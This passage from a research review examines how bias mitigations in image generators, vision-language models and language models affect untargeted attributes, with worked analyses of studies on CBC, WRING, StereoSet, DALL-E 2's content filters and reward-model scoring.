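For nurses, two of the mitigations increased bias on longer prompts. SelfDisc made almost no difference on the short prompt (0.97 to 0.98). Adding accessories to the prompt made the original model's nurses more balanced, at 0.63, but with SelfDisc the score was 0.94. If only the short prompt had been tested, SelfDisc would have looked ineffective for nurses rather than harmful. DGDebias also made nurses and mechanics more skewed on the longer prompts. The measure doesn't show the direction of the skew, so readers can't tell whether the debiased nurses were nearly all women or nearly all men.

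These occupations are not typical of the whole set. On average, the original model was no more biased with additions to the prompt than without, and SelfDisc and DGDebias achieved little on either kind of prompt. The study therefore gives good evidence that a fix can fail on longer prompts for particular occupations, but weak evidence that otherwise successful methods generally fail on longer prompts. Some gender labels may also be wrong, because the researchers used CLIP to assign them. If CLIP associates pink with women, it might label a person in a pink hat as a woman partly because of the hat.

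FairQueue balanced gender on both kinds of prompt, but often by drawing something other than what the prompt described. It scored 0.45 for matching the longer prompts, compared with 0.63 for the original model. Many of its pictures had no recognisable sign of the occupation, and its pictures of doctors looked much like its pictures of assistants.

CBC tries to keep the content of the prompt while controlling its gender associations:

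1. It removes the gender component from the embeddings of the added words and stores what it removed.
2. At each denoising step, it checks whether the half-finished picture is closer to typical pictures of men or of women.
3. If the picture leans towards men, it mixes some of the stored female component back into the text embedding, and vice versa.
4. It adjusts the attention layers so that the change disturbs the rest of the picture less.

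The bias adherence score provides the first estimate of bias, before there is an image to check. Without it, the average discrepancy on the longer prompts rose from 0.04 to 0.16, so the score is useful even though it is a poor measure of bias. CBC's images matched the longer prompts almost as well as the original model's (0.62 compared with 0.63). Li, Chang and Chen evaluated only gender, so CBC's effects on race and age bias are unknown.

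They also found a limit to this kind of removal. When they removed the "woman" component from both "an assistant" and "a pink hat", the model drew a hat with nobody wearing it. This is an unusually clear case of entanglement, because the direction for "woman" also encodes the presence of a person.

### Changing the scene but not the job

In *ContextBias*, Kolli, Emami and colleagues (2026) varied the place and activity in prompts for 92 occupations. Each occupation appeared with no context, in a related context such as a doctor in a clinic, and in an unrelated one such as a doctor in a supermarket. Rewordings brought the total to 1,656 prompts. Four models (FLUX.1, SDXL, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Qwen-Image) each generated ten images per prompt, 66,240 in all, and a vision-language model labelled the people, clothes, objects and scenery. The researchers did not test debiased models, so their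 results show what a mitigation has to overcome but cannot show that one made bias worse.

For some occupations, changing the setting in the prompt barely affected the gender of the people shown. Across the three conditions, dancers were women in 98–100% of the images, depending on the model, and nurses were women in 99%. Mechanics were men in 94–100%. Kolli and colleagues chose these occupations as examples of persistent imbalance, so the results do not represent all 92 occupations.

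The broader claim, that unrelated contexts make attributes more concentrated, depends on how the researchers calculate the average. Their measure, Bias Intensity, is:

Bias Intensity = 1 − entropy of the labels / log(number of possible labels)

The measure is 0 when every label is equally common and 1 when only one label occurs. It rose from 0.452 without context to 0.499 in unrelated contexts when all occupations were pooled, but fell from 0.724 to 0.694 when it was calculated for each occupation and then averaged.

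The pooled gender imbalance can rise even as the average imbalance within occupations falls. Suppose that without context, all nurses are women and all mechanics are men, in equal numbers. The pooled value is then 0, while each occupation has a value of 1. If a supermarket setting makes 30% of the nurses men, the pooled images become 65% male and the pooled value rises to 0.07. The average for the two occupations falls to 0.56 because the stereotype of nurses has weakened. As Kolli and colleagues acknowledge, unrelated contexts pulled different occupations towards a shared default rather than strengthening each occupation's own stereotype.

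They also report that 93.3% of the associations between an occupation and a label were stable when the wording changed. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the average label appeared in only 1.2% of the images, and a label that is nearly always absent will usually stay absent. The figures for gender in particular occupations are better evidence, and the labels behind them seem reliable. When a prompt specified a gender, the labelling model recorded the same one in at least 99.3% of cases. For skin tone, the match was only 50% on FLUX.1, although the image generator may have caused some of those errors.

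These results seem to conflict with those of Plitsis and colleagues, who found that a few words can shift the gender balance considerably. Much of the difference probably comes from the choice of prompts. Kolli and colleagues removed contexts that might evoke stereotypes, while the search program looked for them. A supermarket is only weakly associated with gender, so the occupation's association dominates. A pink hat has its own gender association, which a mitigation trained only on occupation names was not trained to counter.

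### Fixes that held up better

Some mitigations have done well on new prompts. In tests on FLUX.1 with more complex scenes, *FairFlow* kept a good trade-off between demographic balance and fidelity to the prompt. Fair Diffusion sometimes achieved better balance, but its images matched the prompts noticeably less closely.

*Training-Free Debiasing of Diffusion Models via CLIP-Guided Denoising Optimization* (2026) reports that its method still improved the gender and racial balance when the prompt changed from "Photo portrait of a pilot, a person" to "a photo of a pilot". Both templates are short and name only an occupation, so this change is a mild test. The paper also reports that the method improved the gender balance for occupations outside the main experiments.

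Another common check is whether a mitigation changes unrelated pictures. *LightFair* (2025) took 16 prompts written by real users, generated six images from each with the original and debiased models, and found the results almost identical. The paper presents this as a success, and it is one for pictures without people, such as one of kissing dinosaurs. But if a picture shows an unnamed person and hardly changes, that person's apparent gender and race probably haven't changed either. The check shows that the mitigation preserves content, but it isn't evidence that the mitigation improves balance on those prompts.

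*IMPLICIT-Bench* suggests that fixes transfer poorly partly because they work best with information about the stereotype that a particular prompt evokes. Giving mitigations this information raised a combined score for low bias and fidelity to the prompt by 7.9 to 9.5 points out of 100. Information from other prompts also lowered bias, but the loss of fidelity outweighed the gain. Even prompts retrieved for their similarity shared the original prompt's pair of stereotyped attributes only 4% of the time.

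### When the prompt already names the gender

A user may also ask for a man or a woman outright. According to *A Closed-Form Solution for Debiasing Vision-Language Models with Utility Guarantees* (2026), many debiased models then have trouble drawing the group that used to dominate. The original Stable Diffusion readily draws male doctors, but a model adjusted to produce more women often fails to draw a male doctor on request. Neutral prompts cannot reveal this damage from the mitigation, so the paper tests 34 neutral occupation prompts alongside 34 that name the dominant gender.

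Even when a model draws the requested gender, it may portray men and women differently. *Strike a POSE* (Chakraborty, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) generated pairs of pictures from the same random noise, with prompts that differed only in the word "man" or "woman". A vision-language model described each person's activity, gaze, clothes and surroundings without mentioning gender. The pictures tended to show men doing the job and women posing for the camera. The difference in posture appeared only when the prompt named an occupation, and was larger in occupations with few women.

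In the paper's examples, Fair Diffusion left the woman posing or idle in every pair, even when given instructions about which features to correct. The original model had the same bias, and Fair Diffusion did not remove it. Counting the men and women in these images would not reveal it. The researchers' own method averages the model's predictions for a man and a woman during the early denoising steps, when the layout forms, and then follows the user's prompt. On four models, it reduced the gap in posture, activity and layout by 79–97% and kept the requested gender in at least 95% of images.

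### Does overlapping attention show hidden bias?

Chakraborty, Faklaris and colleagues (2025), in *BIASMAP*, looked for surviving bias inside the image network. An attention map shows which parts of a picture respond most strongly to a word, and their technique can produce one even for a word that is not in the prompt. For each picture, they took the 30% of the area that responds most to the occupation and the 30% that responds most to "gender", and calculated:

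overlap = area in both regions / area in at least one region

Two unrelated regions of this size would share 9% of the picture and together cover 51%, so chance alone gives an overlap of about 0.18. The researchers generated 100 images for each of 20 occupations on Stable Diffusion 1.5. Disparity is the gap between the shares of men and women:

| Mitigation | Gender disparity | Overlap with "gender" |
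|---|---|---|
| None | 0.59 | 0.363 |
| Fair Diffusion | 0.14 | 0.393 |
| ITI-GEN | 0.17 | 0.358 |
| H-Space | 0.09 | 0.312 |
| Unified Concept Editing | 0.25 | 0.352 |
| BiasMap | 0.48 | 0.215 |
| Fair Diffusion and BiasMap | 0.16 | 0.189 |

Fair Diffusion cut the disparity by three-quarters, but the overlap, the share of the "gender" region that also responds to the occupation, rose from about 53% to 56%. The increase is small but probably real, since it occurred in 19 of the 20 occupations on the same prompts. H-Space, which edits the network's internal representation, lowered both the disparity and the overlap.

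A similar increase for race is doubtful. In the summary figures, the overlap rises from 0.414 to 0.438 with Fair Diffusion, but the figures for individual occupations average 0.441 before and 0.438 after. Fair Diffusion and ITI-GEN also have identical figures in every occupation, which suggests a copying error.

Chakraborty and colleagues interpret overlap as a stereotype that remains in the network after the output looks balanced. The overlap may instead show where the model draws a person. Every prompt included the phrase "the face of", and gender is most visible in the face. The word for an occupation also has to influence the person in the picture. Even a perfectly balanced model would therefore probably show considerable overlap.

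The published figures for individual occupations support this simpler reading. Journalists were split almost evenly between men and women but had an overlap of 0.434, while mechanics were 94% one gender and had an overlap of 0.175, no more than chance. Across all 20 occupations, the correlation between disparity and overlap is about −0.3, so the more skewed occupations had, if anything, slightly less overlap.

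To support their interpretation, the researchers compared the map for "race" with maps for other words. Overlap was 0.40 for "ethnicity" and 0.25 for "language", so the word closer in meaning to "race" overlapped more. But the average overlap between "race" and an occupation was 0.414, higher than for "ethnicity", which would be hard to explain if overlap mainly measured similarity in meaning.

Their own mitigation is a more direct test, because it adjusts each denoising step to reduce the overlap. For gender, it brought the overlap close to chance but lowered the disparity only from 0.59 to 0.48. Adding it to Fair Diffusion did not improve the gender balance. The results for race support their view best, since reducing the overlap from 0.414 to 0.250 cut the disparity from 0.82 to 0.38, nearly as much as Fair Diffusion did.

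The rise in overlap under Fair Diffusion is evidence that the mitigation changed where the network directs its attention, but not that it strengthened a stereotype. A better test would check whether debiased occupations with high overlap become skewed again more readily than those with low overlap when the prompt adds a pink hat or a new setting. BiasMap cannot test this because it uses a single prompt template.

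## Do models that produce text show the same side effects?

Models that caption pictures, answer questions or continue a text can also get worse on attributes that a mitigation did not target, but how often is uncertain. In the largest controlled test, on ten small language models, scores for untargeted attributes fell significantly in 31.5% of cases. However, those scores combine bias with coherence, and three of the four techniques usually failed to reduce the bias they targeted. For vision-language models, there is a mathematical reason to expect side effects from one common mitigation, and modest evidence that they occur.

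### Removing a direction from an embedding

CLIP represents pictures and text as embeddings in the same space. To search a photo collection, a program can rank the pictures by the cosine similarity between their embeddings and the query's. If the embedding of "a photo of a leader" is closer to those of pictures of men than of women, pictures of men will tend to rank higher. Projection debiasing removes the part of the query's embedding that lies along the directions for men and women.

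Gerych, Parent and colleagues (2026), in *Wring Out the Bias*, show why this can strengthen other biases. They define a query's racial bias, for example, as its similarity to one race minus its similarity to another. If all the embeddings have a length of 1, the bias after projection is:

new bias = (old bias − the part carried by the removed component) / length of what remains

Removing the gender direction shortens the query vector, so dividing the result by its length enlarges any remaining bias. If the gender and race directions are at right angles, the projection removes no racial bias, so any racial bias in the query must grow. If the directions overlap, racial bias can grow or shrink.

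This side effect can therefore occur without entanglement. In the researchers' tests on photographs of people, the gender and race directions were almost at right angles, with an average cosine similarity of at most about 0.03.

Their alternative, WRING, replaces the removed component with one of the same length that is equally similar to men and women. The whole embedding keeps its original length, so nothing else is enlarged. With invented numbers for a query:

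| Component | Original | After projection | After WRING |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender difference | 0.60 | 0 | 0 |
| Race | 0.48 | 0.60 | 0.48 |
| Topic of the query | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| Equally male and female | 0 | 0 | 0.60 |

Projection increases both the race and topic components by a quarter. Race is three-quarters as strong as the topic in every column. The search results could still become more racially skewed, because removing gender gives race more influence on which pictures rank highest. They could also match the topic better. WRING avoids both changes by giving weight to something unrelated to the topic.

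Gerych and colleagues tested three versions of CLIP on photographs of people, dogs and clothes. They removed one concept, such as gender, and checked how the top search results changed on another, such as race. Projection changed the untargeted bias much more than WRING did. However, they measured only the size of the change, not its direction. If a racial gap of 20 points grows to 30 or shrinks to 10, the result is 50% either way. These experiments show that projection changes other biases, but not that it usually makes them worse.

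A smaller experiment does give the direction. The researchers used CLIP to classify hair colour in photographs of celebrities, applied each mitigation to gender, and measured how much accuracy differed between groups. FairerCLIP is a rival method that needs labels and training. The gaps, in percentage points, were:

| Mitigation for gender | Gender | Age | Skin tone | Nose shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
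| None | 17.0 | 1.6 | 5.3 | 5.0 |
| Projection | 11.9 | 5.1 | 6.4 | 7.3 |
| WRING | 9.2 | 4.1 | 8.9 | 5.2 |
| FairerCLIP | 11.7 | 13.5 | 12.8 | 13.5 |

All three methods narrowed the gender gap and widened every other gap. FairerCLIP widened the other three by an average of 9.3 points, projection by 2.3 and WRING by 2.1. WRING's advantage over projection nearly disappears here, and WRING widened the skin tone gap more than projection did. The table has no margins of error, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

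### Balanced photographs, unbalanced scenes

Developers can also balance the training pictures instead of changing a finished model. They usually do this by resampling, which means repeating or dropping photographs until each labelled object appears equally often with men and women. Hirota, Andrews and colleagues (2024) explain in *Resampled Datasets Are Not Enough* why a model trained on such data can still infer gender from the scene.

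One reason is that combinations of objects can remain unbalanced. Suppose that 25 men appear with both a dog and a pizza, 25 men with neither, 25 women with only a dog and 25 women with only a pizza. Each object appears with 25 men and 25 women, but knowing which objects are present is always enough to tell the person's gender. Another reason is that many of the relevant cues are unlabelled, such as the colours in a photograph or the distance between a person and an object.

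The researchers trained three captioning models on photographs from COCO, a standard collection, and measured gender bias in two ways. For the guess ratio, they masked the people in the test pictures and compared how often the model still guessed "man" or "woman". An unbiased model would score 1. The other measure, LIC, reflects how much the wording of the captions gives away gender, compared with captions by humans. An unbiased model would score 0. Each cell shows the guess ratio, then LIC:

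| Mitigation | ClipCap | BLIP-2 | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5 / 2.2 | 5.7 / 4.7 | 4.7 / 4.7 |
| Repeating photographs | 3.2 / 3.5 | 3.8 / 3.0 | 4.1 / 1.6 |
| Dropping photographs | 1.4 / 4.1 | 1.4 / 3.2 | 2.0 / 3.9 |
| LIBRA, which edits the captions | 6.5 / 0.5 | 6.3 / 1.9 | 6.7 / 2.3 |
| Synthetic people | 1.3 / 0.3 | 1.2 / 2.5 | 1.4 / 0.5 |

Resampling reduced both kinds of bias in BLIP-2 and the Transformer. In ClipCap, dropping photographs brought the guess ratio closer to 1 but nearly doubled LIC. LIBRA lowered LIC but worsened the guess ratio in all three models, so an evaluator who used only LIC would have missed the worse guess ratio. Both measures concern gender, so these results do not show whether racial bias changed.

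The last row is the researchers' own method. An image generator makes two versions of each photograph, replacing the person with a synthetic man in one and a synthetic woman in the other, and leaves the rest of the scene alone. Every object, colour and combination in the background then appears equally often with men and women, even if nobody has labelled it. Because the generator can add its own stereotypes, the method produces 30 candidates for each gender and keeps the one that best matches the prompt and preserves the original objects and colours.

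Gender cues weakened but did not disappear. In a separate object-recognition test with ResNet-50, the guess ratio fell from 6.3 to 1.1, and accuracy barely changed. The predicted objects still revealed more about a person's gender than the correct labels did, and this excess fell only from 13.4 to 7.5.

Balanced data do not guarantee a balanced text model either. *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation* (2025) notes that several studies of relatively small language models found no correlation between bias in the data and bias in the model, and that hardly any studies have tested larger models.

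### Chat models that refuse to answer

Many bias tests for chat models that accept images ask about the person in a photograph, for instance whether she is a CEO or a secretary. Models with strong guardrails (safety measures that block certain requests) often decline to answer. Hirota, Boone and colleagues (2026) tried prompts from four such tests in *Guardrail-Agnostic Societal Bias Evaluation in Large Vision-Language Models*. GPT-5 gave no usable answer to between 49% and 97% of the prompts, depending on the test, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet to between 81% and 100%. The rates for three open models ranged from 35% to 94%.

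A refusal can be the right response. The researchers also counted answers such as "unsure" as refusals, and "unsure" is the only sensible reply to a question about which of two strangers is more intelligent. But if a model refuses nearly all of a test's questions, the few remaining answers reveal little about how it treats people in other conversations.

Their own test attaches a photograph as if it showed the user and asks for something unrelated:

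- a short story about an imaginary person
- an explanation of a term in a subject such as physics or music
- an answer to a multiple-choice exam question

The model has no reason to treat users differently in these tasks, and none of the models tested refused. For stories, the researchers ignored the character's gender, race and age, and compared other details, such as job and education, between groups of users. With two groups, the score for a job is:

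score = 100 × |2 × share of those stories written for men − 1|

If 70% of the stories about mechanics are for men, the score is 40. The researchers averaged such scores over jobs and other details. Explanations were scored by how often each group received the most technical one, and exam answers by differences in accuracy. All 20 models showed some bias, and it was much larger in stories than in the other tasks:

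| Model | Stories: gender / race | Explanations: gender / race | Exam questions: gender / race |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 14.5 / 16.8 | 3.6 / 4.6 | 0.5 / 0.4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 21.6 / 17.7 | 3.4 / 3.8 | 1.3 / 0.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 27.3 / 21.9 | 3.8 / 4.7 | 1.7 / 1.9 |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 48.0 / 26.5 | 2.9 / 4.3 | 1.4 / 0.9 |

Chance inflates these scores, so even an unbiased model would score above zero. A job that appears in only one story scores 100. For race, with seven groups, a job that appears in 70 stories would score about 14 on average even if the model ignored race, so the race scores for stories may be partly noise. The examples are more informative than the scores, since GPT-4o tended to write about mechanics for men and nurses for women.

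As a first attempt at mitigation, the researchers told Qwen2.5-VL-7B not to judge people by race, gender, age, body type or other physical characteristics. The gender score for stories fell from 27.32 to 25.22, equivalent to a two-way split changing from about 64:36 to 63:37. They tried the instruction on one model and one task and reported only the gender score, so the results don't show whether it reduced or increased bias on the other attributes.

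Among the 20 models, those with more gender bias also tended to have more racial bias. The correlation was 0.49 for stories, 0.60 for explanations and 0.93 for exam questions. The researchers conclude that developers should address the two biases together, but the correlations do not show how a mitigation that reduces one bias would affect the other. The correlation for exam questions may be high because less capable models had higher bias scores of both kinds. A model that often guesses will give more erratic answers, which widens the accuracy gaps between any groups.

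*Social Debiasing for Fair Multi-modal LLMs* (Cheng, 2025) more directly supports treating biases together. Training the image-reading model LLaVA-7B on data about many social concepts reduced bias by 64%, compared with 30% for an existing dataset that covered a narrower range.

### Four techniques on ten language models

In the largest of these controlled tests, Chand, Baca and Ferrara (*No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*, 2025) applied four mitigations to ten models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, including versions of Gemma, Llama, Qwen and Mistral. They aimed each mitigation at gender, race, religion and profession in turn, and measured all four attributes every time. This gave 160 experiments and 640 results, 480 of them for untargeted attributes.

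Their test was StereoSet, a collection of short contexts that each have three possible continuations. For "My neighbor is Hispanic", the stereotype is "He doesn't speak English", the anti-stereotype is "He went to college and is a teacher", and the unrelated sentence is "Dogs have funny tails". The model does not write anything. The researchers compare the probabilities that it assigns to the three sentences and calculate:

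- coherence score = percentage of items where the stereotype or the anti-stereotype is more probable than the unrelated sentence
- stereotype score = percentage of items where the stereotype is more probable than the anti-stereotype (50 is unbiased)
- ICAT = coherence score × min(stereotype score, 100 − stereotype score) / 50

ICAT, the combined score, is 100 for a coherent model with no preference between stereotypes and anti-stereotypes. It rose significantly for the targeted attribute in only 33 of 160 cases (20.6%) and fell significantly for untargeted attributes in about 151 of 480 (31.5%).

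A loss of coherence also lowers ICAT, so the 31.5% is not the share of cases in which another bias got worse. A model with a coherence score of 95 and a stereotype score of 60 has an ICAT of 76. If a mitigation reduces these scores to 80 and 55, it halves the bias, since an unbiased model scores 50, but ICAT still falls to 72. In the abstract of the journal version, Chand and colleagues describe the 31.5% as damage to coherence and to performance on the debiasing objectives.

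The results for the targeted attributes raise another doubt. Each technique had 40 runs, one for each model and target:

| Technique | What it does | Runs in which the targeted stereotype score fell |
|---|---|---|
| Logit Steering | Projects out the attribute's direction in the second-to-last layer | 14 (35%) |
| Activation Patching | Does the same in each of the last five layers | 17 (42.5%) |
| Prompt Debiasing | Adds an instruction and neutral examples | 18 (45%) |
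| BiasEdit | Edits weights in the second-to-last layer | 29 (72.5%) |

Random changes to the score would lower it in about half the runs, and only BiasEdit clearly did better than that. The other methods mostly failed to reduce the bias they targeted, so most of their side effects cannot result from a successful fix. Even some apparent successes may not be real, because a drop from 48 to 40 counts as a success even though it moves the model further from balance.

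BiasEdit also had an advantage on this test because the researchers trained it on StereoSet examples, with a loss that pushes the model to assign equal probability to stereotypes and anti-stereotypes. Its results varied far more between runs than those of the other techniques. The three largest beneficial side effects came from BiasEdit, but in one of those runs coherence fell by more than 20%.

The average results look more like general damage than a transfer of bias between attributes. ICAT for profession fell by 3.16 points when the techniques targeted profession and by 3.20 when they targeted race. Both declines are barely significant at the usual 5% level, and neither would remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for the 16 pairs of targeted and measured attributes the researchers compared.

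Coherence fell in seven of the ten models, and the smaller ones generally lost more. Qwen2.5-3B became less coherent and more stereotyped on average. Chand and colleagues attribute the side effects to entanglement, since religion, ethnicity, gender and occupation often appear together in the training text. This is plausible, but their experiments do not rule out that the side effects come from the general disruption any crude edit might cause.

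The best evidence that bias itself shifted is a chart of changes in the stereotype score, which does not measure coherence. Many runs that lowered the score for the targeted attribute raised it for other attributes, while other runs lowered both. Chand and colleagues do not report how many runs fell into each group, and those counts would be better evidence about spillover than the 31.5% figure.

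### Problems with StereoSet

There are 976 test items for race, 827 for profession, 242 for gender and 78 for religion. Changing the model's preference on four items therefore moves the stereotype score by 5.1 points for religion but only 0.4 for race. Religion had both the best and the worst side effects in the study, but with so few items, such extremes would be likely even if religion were no more entangled than the other attributes. Chand and colleagues mention this possibility.

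The sentences are also imperfect measures of prejudice. Critics cited in the paper have found spelling and grammar errors in them, as well as stereotypes that may not reflect harmful bias. The sentences come from modern English-speaking cultures and may not apply elsewhere. In the example about the Hispanic neighbour, the anti-stereotype is twice as long as the stereotype and mentions both a degree and a job. Longer sentences usually have lower probabilities, so unless the scoring corrects for length, a model could give the stereotype a higher probability partly because it is short.

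ICAT can also reward poor models. Chand and colleagues write that a model guessing at random would score 50. But under their formula, such a model would pick one of the two meaningful sentences over the unrelated one two-thirds of the time, so its coherence score and ICAT would both be 66.7. A perfectly coherent model that preferred the stereotype in two-thirds of the items would get the same ICAT.

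Finally, a model's preference between ready-made sentences may not predict what it writes. In the test with users' photographs, models that did well on one task often did badly on another, and correlations between tasks ranged from only −0.11 to 0.21. A mitigation could therefore leave bias in stories even if it passes StereoSet, or help in a particular application even if it fails.

### More precise edits

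Some side effects may come from imprecise techniques. Shan and Mueller (2026) used sparse autoencoders, the same kind of tool that Shi and colleagues applied to image generators, to find and remove features in the language model Gemma-2-9B. They chose some features by their contribution to the model's answers (attribution) and others by their correlation with demographic groups. Removing the features chosen by attribution reduced racial and gender stereotypes about professions without making the model worse at recognising names.

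But the same approach increased overall bias in tasks about education, where removing the correlated features worked better. A developer would need to test each kind of task separately, even when the attribute is the same.

In *Breaking Down Bias*, Ma, Salinas and colleagues (2025) found a similar limit when they pruned language models, removing parts of the network. Pruning that reduced racial bias in financial decisions worked poorly for commercial transactions. They concluded that a model represents racial bias partly as a general concept and partly in ways specific to the context.

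### From text to images

If a fix for racial bias does not carry over even from financial decisions to commercial transactions, results from text are a weak guide to pictures. The measurements also differ, since StereoSet measures a model's preference between sentences, whereas most tests of image generators count the people shown. A language model can also write about a doctor without mentioning age or race, so its text may not reveal spillover that would be obvious in a picture.

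The text results are most relevant where the two kinds of model share a part, such as CLIP's text encoder, or a method, such as projection. The formula from Gerych and colleagues may partly explain why debiasVL, which also uses projection, worsened racial bias when it targeted gender. But the formula describes only similarity between embeddings, and an image network does much more with an embedding than compare it with others. Testing this explanation would require generating pictures from the same prompts with projection and with WRING, then comparing the mix of races.

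Language models can also affect pictures directly, because some image products use them to rewrite prompts before generating an image. If a mitigation made the language model more likely to describe nurses as young, the pictures would probably show younger nurses, even if the image generator stayed the same.

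## What have diversity and safety measures in released products done to other biases?

Some measures in released products were meant to make pictures safer or more attractive, and changed social biases by accident. Others were meant to show a wider range of people. When OpenAI filtered sexual and violent pictures out of DALL-E 2's training data, women became scarcer in the data, and reweighting largely corrected this. Google's attempt to diversify the people in Gemini's pictures led to historically inaccurate images. Side effects on other attributes are harder to establish because the companies have published few before-and-after figures.

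### Filtering out sexual and violent pictures

In a 2022 post about DALL-E 2, OpenAI explained that it had trained classifiers to find sexual and violent pictures and removed the pictures they flagged before training the generator. It set the classifiers to catch nearly all such pictures, accepting many false alarms. The filters removed about 5% of the dataset, and most of the removed pictures did not break OpenAI's content rules.

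To test the filters, OpenAI trained two versions of GLIDE, an earlier image generator, with the same settings, one on the full dataset and one on the filtered dataset. For the prompt "a ceo", the first version generated more men than women, and the second generated almost only men. To explain this, OpenAI suggested that the dataset may show women in sexualised contexts more often than men, and that the classifiers may themselves be biased. Either would make the filters remove more pictures of women.

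Captions supported this explanation. After filtering, "woman" appeared in them 14% less often and "man" 6% less often. If the two words had been equally common before, "woman" would have gone from 50% to about 48% of their combined uses, a much smaller shift than the one OpenAI described for chief executives. The filters may have affected some kinds of picture more than others, or the model may have amplified the change. OpenAI gave no counts for the "ceo" pictures, so it is hard to tell why the shifts differed.

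The company then reweighted the filtered data:

1. A small classifier estimates the probability that a picture came from the full dataset and not the filtered one.
2. The picture's weight is P(full) / P(filtered). If the classifier puts the probability of "full" at 0.8, the weight is 0.8 / 0.2 = 4.
3. Training multiplies the picture's loss by its weight, as if the picture appeared four times.

OpenAI deliberately used a weak classifier to weight the filtered pictures. Every picture that survives the filters is in both the filtered and unfiltered datasets, so a perfect classifier would give them all the same weight and correct nothing. A weak classifier detects only broad categories that have become rarer, and gives the remaining pictures in those categories more weight.

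With the weights applied, one of the words "man" and "woman" was 1% less frequent than in the full dataset and the other was 1% more frequent. It is unclear which is which, because the post swaps the two words when it repeats the earlier figures. Most of the other keywords that OpenAI checked also moved back towards their original frequency. After further training with the weights, a filtered model behaved much more like the unfiltered one.

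This is good evidence that a safety measure created a gender bias and that a correction removed most of it from the data. But the correction was meant only to undo the filters' effect. The unfiltered model already drew more male chief executives, and that bias remained.

For DALL·E 3, OpenAI relaxed the broad filters and added narrower ones for material such as graphic sexual images. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) reports that this reduced the bias against generating women, but gives no figures. An early version still sometimes produced suggestive pictures from harmless prompts, especially pictures of women. OpenAI therefore added a classifier that checks finished pictures and, if necessary, triggers a second attempt that steers away from sexual content. On prompts chosen to provoke suggestive pictures, the rate of such pictures fell to 0.7%. The card doesn't report how often these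 checks affected pictures of women and of men, so a gender imbalance could have returned at this stage.

### Scoring pictures for quality

Quality measures can also favour some groups. A reward model scores a picture on its appeal or on how well it matches the prompt. Developers use these scores to select training data, fine-tune generators and pick the best of several pictures.

*Bias at the End of the Score* (Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared the scores of similar pictures that differed mainly in the person's apparent race or gender. HPS and ImageReward, which were trained on human preferences, ranked pictures of White people highest and those of Asian people lowest, even when the prompt contained an unflattering word such as "dishonest". VQAScore, which uses a vision-language model to estimate whether a picture matches the prompt, ranked pictures of White people highest for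 flattering prompts but much lower for unflattering ones. CLIP generally ranked pictures of Black people lowest.

For occupations, the scores tended to follow the US workforce, with men's faces scoring higher for mostly male jobs and women's for mostly female ones. The only exceptions were a substantial number of mostly female jobs for which men's faces scored higher.

The researchers also tested the effect of optimising pictures for a higher score. They left the generator unchanged and adjusted each picture's random starting noise over 100 steps. They had selected starting noise that produced, for example, a Black female doctor from a prompt that mentioned neither race nor gender. Optimising for HPS turned 89.2% of non-White people White, compared with 76.1% for ImageReward and 36.2% for CLIP. People who were White at the start nearly always stayed White. Optimising for ImageReward also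 turned more than 39% of women into men.

The reward models seem to have influenced the direction of the change, because non-White people mostly stayed non-White when the researchers lowered the score instead of raising it. Part of the change could also come from the generator's defaults. If it usually draws White doctors, almost any disturbance of carefully selected noise might make it draw them again.

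A separate test used prompts that named the person's gender and often an everyday activity, such as eating a pizza. Optimising for PickScore, another model of human preferences, raised the share of pictures that a classifier flagged as sexual or otherwise unsuitable. The share rose by 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men.

HPS shifted race more than the other two, even though its developers had used a language model to remove bias from the prompts in its training data. Cleaning the prompts did not remove preferences from people's choices between pictures or from the pictures themselves.

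These experiments used three fast, openly available generators, and the race labels came from CLIP. Abdel Magid and colleagues did not test fine-tuning or any released product, so the size of the effect in practice is unknown. It could be large wherever a program picks one picture from several. Suppose a generator draws White people half the time and a product shows the highest-scoring of four pictures. If the reward model always preferred White people, 94% of the chosen pictures would show a White person (1 − 0.5⁴). Naming a race in the prompt would avoid this, since all four pictures would then show people of that race.

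### Instructions for better prompts

Many newer image generators use a language model to interpret the user's prompt. The developer gives that model a system prompt, a standing instruction that the user normally doesn't see. Qwen-Image's developers, for example, use a system prompt that requests details such as colour, shape, texture and spatial relationships but doesn't mention people.

Park, An and colleagues (2025), in *Aligned but Stereotypical?*, examined whether such instructions affect demographic bias. They wrote 1,024 prompts at four levels of detail:

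- an occupation, such as "a botanist"
- an occupation with one attribute, such as "an Asian botanist"
- the same with an activity, such as listening to music
- a long description that a language model wrote from the occupation

Eight open models, four of which used a language model to process the prompt, each generated ten images per prompt. A vision-language model labelled gender, age, ethnicity and appearance, and the researchers measured how far each attribute was from equal shares on a scale from 0 to 1, leaving out any attribute that the prompt specified. With only ten images per prompt, even a perfectly balanced model would score roughly 0.3 by chance.

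The image generators that use a language model were slightly more biased overall. With InternVL3's labels, two of them averaged 0.865, compared with 0.824 for the four generators without one. With GPT-4o's labels, however, FLUX.1 Kontext, which has no language model, scored worse than SANA1.5, which has one. The generators also differ in size and training data, so this comparison cannot isolate the effect of the language model.

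Removing the default system prompt is a cleaner test, and it lowered average bias across all prompts from 0.902 to 0.890 on Qwen-Image and from 0.876 to 0.867 on SANA1.5. The system prompt therefore accounts for little of the bias in the images, although removing it clearly reduced the number of gendered words decoded from the models' internal text representations.

Those words matched the demographics of the pictures 64% of the time, which Park and colleagues take as evidence that bias passes from the text to the image. Chance could produce similar agreement. If the text and the pictures each independently indicated men three-quarters of the time and women otherwise, they would agree on gender 62.5% of the time.

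The researchers also tried instructions meant to reduce bias. On the plain occupation prompts, the scores were:

| System prompt | Qwen-Image | SANA1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's default | 0.859 | 0.857 |
| None | 0.845 | 0.847 |
| Fixed fairness instruction | 0.880 | 0.872 |
| FairPro | 0.804 | 0.746 |

The fixed instruction made both models slightly more biased than the default did, but Park and colleagues report no margins of error, so the differences may be noise. Their method, FairPro, has the language model identify stereotypes a prompt might evoke and write a new instruction for that prompt. This worked better, but most of the measured bias remained.

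They also found that ethnic bias was higher when a prompt specified another attribute, such as gender or age, than when it named only the occupation. It rose from 0.773 to 0.881 on SANA1.5 and from 0.725 to 0.828 on Qwen-Image. The prompt "a female civil engineer", for instance, often produced white women with blonde hair. A product that added only "female" to half its prompts could balance gender but narrow the range of ethnicities.

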